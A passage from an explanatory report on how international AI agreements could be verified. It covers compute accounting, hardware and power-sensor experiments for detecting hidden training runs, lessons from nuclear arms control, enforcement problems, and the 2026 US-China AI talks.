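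10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 10^25 FLOP

in that time. This is the amount of training above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks and gives its developer extra duties.

The same data centre would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If inspectors could not account for 5 per cent of that, about 6 × 10^24 FLOP would be unexplained. That is too little for a run of 10^25 FLOP, but the unexplained total would reach that size after about 19 months. Two such data centres could reach it together in less than ten months.

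Inspectors need to account for a larger share of the computing at larger sites, just as they do for the plutonium at larger plants. To keep the computing unaccounted for in a year below 10^25 FLOP, they would have to account for 92 per cent of it at a site with 10,000 chips and 99.2 per cent at a site with 100,000. Leading developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, according to Baker and colleagues.

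The result also depends heavily on the utilisation figure. If inspectors assume 40 per cent and the chips achieve 50, the inspectors will miss about 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year, five times the gap in the example. Utilisation varies with the job and with how the chips are connected. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable figure as an open research problem.

### Repeating a sample of the declared work

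Compute accounting is useful only if developers ran the jobs they declared. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors repeat some of those jobs, as do Baker and colleagues. A developer would keep its code, its data and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick an interval at random, load the earlier copy onto a separate computer, repeat the training steps, and check that the result matches the later copy.

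Inspectors would not have to repeat much of the recorded computation. If 5 per cent of the records were false, a random sample of 59 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if only 0.1 per cent were false, inspectors would need 3,200 checks for a 96 per cent chance. These numbers stay the same however many records there are, so sampling works well for very large data centres.

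Finding a computer on which to repeat the work is harder. The developer must be sure that its model will not leak from the inspectors' computer, and the inspectors must be sure that the developer has not tampered with that computer. Scher and Thiergart call a computer that both sides trust "a tall order". Exact repetition is also difficult, because the same model can give slightly different results from the same input. Inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to accept, and accepting large differences would let some false records through.

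### The six layers

Baker and colleagues group the possible checks into six "layers", each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself. The layers rely on security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure power use and other physical effects, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

Security features inside the chips could give inspectors the most detailed view. A chip with secure boot starts only with approved software, and that software could keep a signed record of every job. But inspectors would have to trust a chip that a company in a rival country may have designed or made. They might also have to replace chips already in use.

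Ansari cites estimates that a secure counter of each chip's operations could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, but Nvidia built the counters to find faults, and they have little protection against tampering. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that those most necessary for a treaty were the least developed.

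Network devices might be quicker to introduce because engineers could add them to existing data centres. Cankaya and colleagues have designed one that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would calculate a hash of all the data passing through, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would store the hashes without seeing the data. If they later asked for the records behind a hash, the operator could not substitute invented ones, because the hashes would not match.

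The device is meant to make it infeasible to secretly send the results of an undeclared job out of the building. It would not stop the job from running or help with data centres that inspectors did not know about. Nobody has built one yet. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration model would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

A simpler approach is to restrict the connections between chips. Chips have to exchange enormous amounts of data during training, but a chip that answers customers' questions mostly sends and receives text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The group could serve text to customers but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. They also estimate that engineers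 could design and test one version of the sealed second processor in less than two years. Petrie and colleagues later described that device in detail.

The layers that depend on people need much less preparation. Training a large model secretly would involve many engineers, and any of them might report it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each person who knows has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting a violation in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is then 64 per cent if 20 people know and 23 per cent if five know. A government that picks loyal people and threatens their families could make the real figures much lower, which is why Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes is unclear.

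Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission, but a government may be unwilling to reveal how it got the evidence, and other countries may not believe what it shows.

If each of the six layers had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, and the layers were independent, at least one would catch it 98 per cent of the time. But some of them would probably fail together. Interviews and whistleblower programmes, for example, both need staff who are willing to talk, so a loyal workforce would weaken both.

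Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the methods they examined would need years of research before they could be used. The table shows the rough state of these methods in 2026.

| Method | What it mainly checks | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site, with cameras | Completeness | Could start now if governments allowed it |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Completeness | In use, but reliable only for large sites |
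| Whistleblowers and interviews | All three questions | Could start soon, with unknown effectiveness |
| Location reports from chips | Completeness | Needs more secure chips |
| Repeating sampled work | Correctness | Needs a computer both sides trust |
| Devices that record network traffic | Correctness and completeness | Designs only |
| Power and current sensors | Correctness and completeness | Small experiments and simulations |
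| Secure records inside chips | All three questions | Early versions, probably breakable |

### Experiments on single chips and small groups

In April 2026 Ansari noted that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use. Researchers have since published several such rates.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded, once a second, nine measurements that Nvidia chips already produce, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They did 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop's to the kinds in data centres, totalling about 117 chip-hours. About 60 per cent of the runs were training, and the rest were inference or unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining and video processing. They used some of the runs to teach a program to tell training from other work, then tested it on the rest.

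The program was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It recognised 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of the other work. That false-alarm rate would be a problem where training was rare. If hidden training took up 1 per cent of a data centre's time, about three in four alarms would be false.

Companies might accept this kind of monitoring fairly readily, because the readings contain nothing about a model's weights or data. However, the operator controls the software that reports the readings. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results hold only if the operator cannot falsify the readings, and the protection needed to prevent this does not yet exist.

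In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by using a measuring device that an inspector could own. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and sampled the current about ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, which covered 25 non-AI workloads and 17 openly available language models, each performing inference and three kinds of training. The models had between 4 billion and 21 billion parameters.

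Their program sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not encountered. It recognised training mainly by the quieter current when the chip updates the model's parameters. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent at a sampling rate 256 times lower, so inspectors might manage with much simpler equipment. But they would need physical access to the chips, and Gargiulo and Kulp think inspectors would probably have to monitor the site continuously. Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training that they had disguised.

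In both studies, the program needed examples of training to learn what to look for. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson instead recorded a chip's supply current while it did only permitted work, and used these recordings to fit a program that flagged anything different. An inspector using this method would not have to guess what a forbidden job might look like.

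Kimpson also used one H200 chip, and a model with 168 million parameters. He collected 23.4 hours of recordings, including a test day on which he hid episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among declared inference. The monitor raised an alarm when it flagged at least three of five overlapping five-second windows. It detected all 188 episodes that he scored, and the median delay was 3.0 seconds for episodes that set off a new alarm.

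The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time. It ran declared inference for only about 28 minutes. The monitor raised no false alarms during those minutes, but a test that short cannot rule out a rate of up to about six an hour during inference.

An alarm from Kimpson's monitor shows only that the chip is doing something its owner did not declare. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time even when the undeclared work was unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which is a reason to investigate but not proof of a violation.

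Disguised workloads reduced detection in some of these experiments, to 43 per cent in the hardest case. Corrupted reference recordings reduced detection in Kimpson's.

### From a few chips to a data centre

None of the three experiments used more than eight chips together, while companies train leading models on tens of thousands. Rahman and Tajdari came closest to real conditions, training models of up to 70 billion parameters on groups of eight data-centre chips. Kimpson's model was more than 400 times smaller than the largest of these.

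A false-alarm rate that is tolerable for one chip may be unmanageable for a large site. If each chip raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. Inspectors could decide to respond only when many chips raised an alarm at once, since a large training run would use many chips. That seems sensible, but Kimpson did not test it.

A real operator's permitted work is also much more varied. An operator might serve dozens of models, with far more customers at noon than at midnight, and inspectors would need a reference recording of each kind of work. Those recordings would have to cover several days, because Kimpson's short references, each from a single day, flagged 29 per cent of the same permitted work on other days. He did not test how quickly the recording burden would grow with the number of models.

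Inspectors could measure power for the whole building instead of attaching a probe to every chip. During training, power use tends to rise and fall about once a second, because the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, using a meter that took only two readings a second. At that rate, checking every five-minute recording would produce about three false alarms a day at a data centre that did no training.

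These results came from simulated power data, not from a working data centre. Kimpson and colleagues also note that the program detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so it would also flag other work with a similar rhythm.

A power meter is less useful for compute accounting, because the energy a chip needs for each operation varies a great deal. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this on an older Nvidia chip, the A100, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* In the worst case, inspectors with only a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of what the machine could have done at its declared type of arithmetic. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because chips do some types of arithmetic faster than others. When inspectors could also repeat the declared work and impose further restrictions, the hidden work they could not rule out fell to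 5.9 per cent.

If the lower figure, 5.9 per cent, applied to the data centre with 10,000 chips, about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP a year could go unexplained by the meter. This is three times the gap in the accounting example, because the 5.9 per cent is a share of the chips' full speed, and they achieve only 40 per cent of that speed. It is an upper limit, and a cheat might not be able to hide that much. But inspectors with only a power meter and a sample of repeated work could not rule out that someone had trained a model above the European threshold.

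Better sensors would not reveal the purpose of a permitted workload, whether it is a search for software flaws or a translation job. If inspectors confirmed that a company had run only an approved translation model, they would still have to read the text, or talk to someone who had, to learn whether customers were translating school textbooks or intercepted diplomatic messages.

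## What would limit an AI agreement built on such checks?

A check can catch violators only if governments permit it, and they have often refused. In 2023, before most of the work on power sensors and network devices, Baker concluded that verifying an AI treaty need not be harder than the problems nuclear negotiators had already overcome, as long as governments prepared early.

### The comparison with nuclear arms control

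Baker considered only rules on training large models with thousands of specialised chips, and assumed that features built into the chips would do much of the checking. States might agree, for example, to stop training any model that reached a set score on a test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

He expected much of the nuclear experience to apply to AI. Inspectors would again have to check companies as well as governments, account for dual-use items across a whole country, protect secrets and deal with well-funded cheats. He thought the main difference was that governments gave AI risks a fairly low priority, so they would tolerate less cost and intrusion.

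The location of a data centre may be sensitive, but nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they based nuclear weapons. One rough estimate suggests that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as inspecting nuclear plants, or less. AI has no inspectorate to build on, but the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The two superpowers, for instance, inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

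Baker advised developing secure, private and affordable ways of checking chips, and setting up a limited verification system early, with powers that states could extend quickly once they wanted to. The IAEA's failure in Iraq shows why being able to extend powers quickly matters. Negotiators of the standard safeguards agreement seem to have assumed that intelligence agencies would report any secret plants. When this proved wrong, each state had to accept the Additional Protocol separately, and dozens still have not.

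Later work suggests that the first preparation is feasible but slow. Experimenters can recognise training on a few chips, but the security of records kept inside chips can probably still be broken. Baker's 2025 paper with Kulp and others added layers of verification that do not depend on the chips. The second preparation has not begun, since no international body has the power to inspect AI chips, though governments take the subject more seriously than they did in 2023.

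Baker's focus on training has also become a limitation. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on only a few. Some current models also perform better when they use more computing on each answer, so a check on training alone will miss part of what makes them capable.

### What the critics say

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is also harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead its development, and it changes quickly. Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima left little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons.

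Hatz replies that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ. Researchers can take concepts such as deterrence from it and learn from past mistakes, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946 partly because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead could fail for the same reason. It is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

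This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that AI verification would be manageable. That depends on whether chips are enough like uranium. Chips are harder to find because they emit no radiation, and a published model that anyone can copy has no nuclear counterpart.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, make a more specific criticism in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They point out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They could do so with a neutron detector because the missiles carried different arrangements of warheads.

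No instrument can do this for an AI system's future behaviour. Researchers study a model's internal numbers to try to work out how it reaches its answers, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods are too immature to give results all experts would accept.

Their criticism is convincing for rules about what a model can or will do. It is much weaker for rules about chips and electricity, which inspectors can count or measure, and Hatz found that many researchers had turned to physical inputs for this reason. But the number of chips is only a partial measure of the danger.

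### Where AI falls on the two dimensions

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in their "dead zone" because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and both armed forces and businesses use it widely. Their theory therefore predicts almost no agreements on AI, or perhaps a ban without inspectors, like the one on biological weapons.

Ford (2025) gives a similar reason for pessimism in *Arms Control Challenges in Strategic Technology Competition*. Spies could see a missile silo, but the abilities that matter most in a modern weapon may be deep in its software. Showing an inspector a model's weights would be like handing over the weapon, and revealing a secret software flaw would make it useless to its owner. Ford asks how anyone could verify a treaty on AI weapons while private companies are building AI everywhere, and answers, "I really have no idea."

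Large AI computers are easier to observe than software in general. In the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) places them somewhere between missiles in silos and biotechnology. A large cluster is hard to hide, but it may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces at once.

The theory's prediction therefore depends on what an agreement restricts. A ban on military AI would require inspectors to distinguish military from civilian work, which they usually can't do by examining the hardware. A rule covering all training runs above a certain size would apply to both kinds of work, so inspectors would only have to measure the run. Detection would be easier, but the disclosure problem would remain, because measuring the run may still require entering buildings full of secrets. By Vaynman and Volpe's logic, governments would be most likely to accept checks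 that work from outside the building, as they did with warships.

### Inspectors would see more than they came for

To check the size of a training run, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. Daley warns that the answers could reveal how fast a rival can mobilise its computers in a crisis and where its bottlenecks are. Even brief reports, combined with satellite pictures and hiring records, might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. The other side could store these reports and study them years later with better software.

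He fears that this would become a cycle. A state that is afraid of spying provides less data, so its rival is less sure that it is complying and demands more access, which increases the fear of spying.

Nuclear powers had similar fears but found ways to limit what inspectors learned. Baker describes hosts escorting inspectors, examining their equipment on arrival and covering missile warheads. The 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons let either side suspend nearly all verification while it dispersed its forces in a crisis. The nuclear-weapon states also volunteered to accept IAEA safeguards on their own commercial plants to ease worries about industrial disadvantage. An American offer to open US data centres first might help in the same way.

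Daley wants a stricter standard, which he calls filterability. Monitoring equipment would release only the answer to the agreed question, and the inspected state could check exactly what had been collected and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile government.

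These replies are more convincing for commercial secrets than for military ones. A cover can hide a warhead's shape from inspectors, but the size of a military data centre may itself be secret. Barnett suggests checking such sites from outside, with satellite images, power data and supply records. If an agreement exempted military data centres, a government could do its forbidden training in them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves the same kind of gap for submarine reactors.

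### Better algorithms need fewer chips

A limit on computing is useful only while dangerous models need a lot of it. Researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models, and the estimates Barnett cites suggest that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

If training a model today takes 10,000 chips running for a month, then in two years 1,100 chips could do it in the same time at the slower rate, and three could at the faster rate. Satellites can reliably find only sites with about 10,000 chips or more, so even at the slower rate, a hidden training run would become hard to spot within a year or so.

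Governments could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would cover smaller computers, which are more numerous and easier to hide. Barnett therefore thinks restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require limits on research into more efficient training. Inspectors might interview researchers regularly. He notes that few people can advance the field, so a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed.

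Watching researchers could help for a while, but checking that nobody is working on an idea seems even harder than finding a small biological laboratory. Barnett also accepts that this monitoring would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

Improved algorithms are less of a problem for governments that want only advance warning. The largest developers can use them too, so new abilities will probably still appear first on the largest computers. If everyone had the same algorithms, a group with 1 per cent of the leader's computing would be about four years behind at the slower rate, and a little over a year behind at the faster one. Monitoring the leaders would give other governments some of that time to prepare. A permanent cap would still fail, because the smaller group would eventually reach the forbidden level.

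### Chips may scatter before monitoring begins

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks what could prevent governments from restraining AI later, even if they all wanted to. One of his main concerns is that chips may spread too widely to find. Smugglers leave few records, and governments that expect a ban might secretly stockpile chips beforehand.

Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but an agreement could fail even if most chips stayed there. If inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of the 20.2 million leading chips that Epoch AI counted, about 200,000 would still be missing. That is twenty times the number in the earlier accounting example, where a data centre could do 10^25 FLOP in a month. The missing chips might be spread across hundreds of places, but researchers are getting better at training one model across several sites.

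The best reply is to start with new chips, because only a few factories make the advanced ones. Barnett proposes that governments require new chips to work only if they report their location, and that governments encourage small customers to rent computing remotely instead of buying chips. Old chips break down and fall behind newer ones, so the untracked share of the world's computing should shrink if inspectors can follow new production. Whether it shrinks fast enough depends on how quickly algorithms improve.

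He also wants export controls to keep chip-making equipment in a few countries. But controls on the chips themselves may encourage China to build a supply chain that foreign inspectors know less about. In November 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy while it tried to develop its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same week, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries, which blocks the renting that Barnett recommends. These controls may still be worthwhile for other reasons, but they make it harder to agree on a shared inventory of chips.

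Barnett admits that nobody knows how many scattered chips would be too many, and concludes that governments should act early. That is sensible for cheap measures, such as keeping records of chip sales. The argument is weaker for expensive measures, because the same uncertainty means the danger point could be years away.

### A violation needs a response

Detecting a forbidden training run does little good if the run finishes before anyone stops it, because the model's owner can't prove that every copy has been deleted. Iran, by contrast, could dilute its enriched uranium while inspectors watched. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and developers make many copies during training.

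Governments would therefore have to respond within weeks. If a dispute over access lasted 24 days, the limit in the 2015 Iran agreement, a 30-day training run that started on the same day would be 80 per cent complete when the dispute ended. The same run on twice as many chips would have finished nine days earlier.

The parties would also have to agree on what had happened. Ford stresses that deciding whether a state has broken a treaty takes judgement, because analysts have to compare incomplete evidence with wording that may be unclear. They must also decide whether a false accusation or a missed violation would be worse.

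Daley suggests settling as much as possible in advance. The parties would define a significant breach, monitor runs continuously and set up a fast procedure for challenging suspicious ones. Penalties would begin with closer inspection and could rise to suspending access to each other's markets. Each side could impose these penalties itself, without a Security Council vote.

Barnett goes further and says that governments might ultimately need to threaten military force. He expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would also be willing to enforce the rules on others. He may be right about an obvious emergency, but in the nuclear cases, governments that sincerely opposed proliferation still disagreed about penalties. A war over an ambiguous sensor reading could also be worse than the violation.

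### A bargain for warning only

Daley sets out a less ambitious agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Both could still train models of any size. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that were hard to falsify. A jointly run technical body would compare these records with the chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

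The table compares this with a cap of the kind Barnett describes, which would prohibit training above a limit.

| What inspectors look at | Under a warning agreement, they check that | Under a cap, they check that |
|---|---|---|
| Declared large runs | Each one matches its declaration | None exceeds the limit |
| Undeclared large runs | There are none | There are none |
| Small groups of chips | They are not secretly working together | They are also too small to train a dangerous model, even with better algorithms |
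| Research | No check needed | Nobody is secretly making training more efficient |
| Existing models | No check needed | Nobody is running a dangerous one, if any exists |

A warning agreement and a cap both require inspectors to look for hidden data centres, which is the hardest part of verification. But a warning agreement gives governments less reason to cheat. A state that secretly breaks a cap gains an ability its rival has given up. Under a warning agreement, it could train the same model openly, so secrecy would only help it surprise its rival.

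By the deterrence calculation used earlier for nuclear inspections, inspectors would need a better than 90 per cent chance of catching a cheat who broke a cap to gain a model worth nine times the penalty. They would need only a little over 25 per cent if the cheat broke a warning agreement to gain surprise worth a third of the penalty. These values are invented, but weaker monitoring could plausibly support a warning agreement when it could not support a cap.

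A warning agreement would not stop either country from starting a large, dangerous training run. The other country would only know about it, and may respond by starting a larger one. Daley acknowledges that his proposal depends on conditions that may not hold. Both countries must expect the race to continue without a small lead becoming permanent, because a leader that expected a lasting advantage would have little reason to join. Each must also have more to lose from sudden emergency preparations than to gain from secrecy.

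Even these modest terms leave room for dispute about how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number was a scientific finding. The two sides never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty did not ban underground tests. The parties to an AI agreement would have to decide how large a hidden run inspectors must be able to find, and how soon.

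Daley proposes that scientists from both countries start testing monitoring methods before negotiators take fixed positions. An international group did this for the monitoring of nuclear tests, but it took two decades. He thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps unofficial at first. His proposal is similar to Baker's advice to build something limited early, and it requires less trust than a treaty.

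### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI, but they describe the agreement differently. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House said the countries had "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and that the next exchange would take place *by* November. China's version the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said *in* November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", but China's statement did not use it.

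The two versions otherwise match closely. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he also expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge. A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

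Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed, more specifically, that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

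A promise to keep humans involved in decisions would be hard to check, because an officer who approves every machine recommendation within a second is still formally involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine.

Trump's position is not entirely clear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he said both leaders wanted regulations, but he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

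Press coverage up to 24 November described the leaders' conversation but no separate session of the new dialogue. Verification does not appear in the published September wording on AI, the agenda Bessent described or the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, though officials may have discussed it privately. The incident channel is the closest thing to the warning agreement Daley proposes, but each government would decide what to report, and neither has announced any way to check that reporting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
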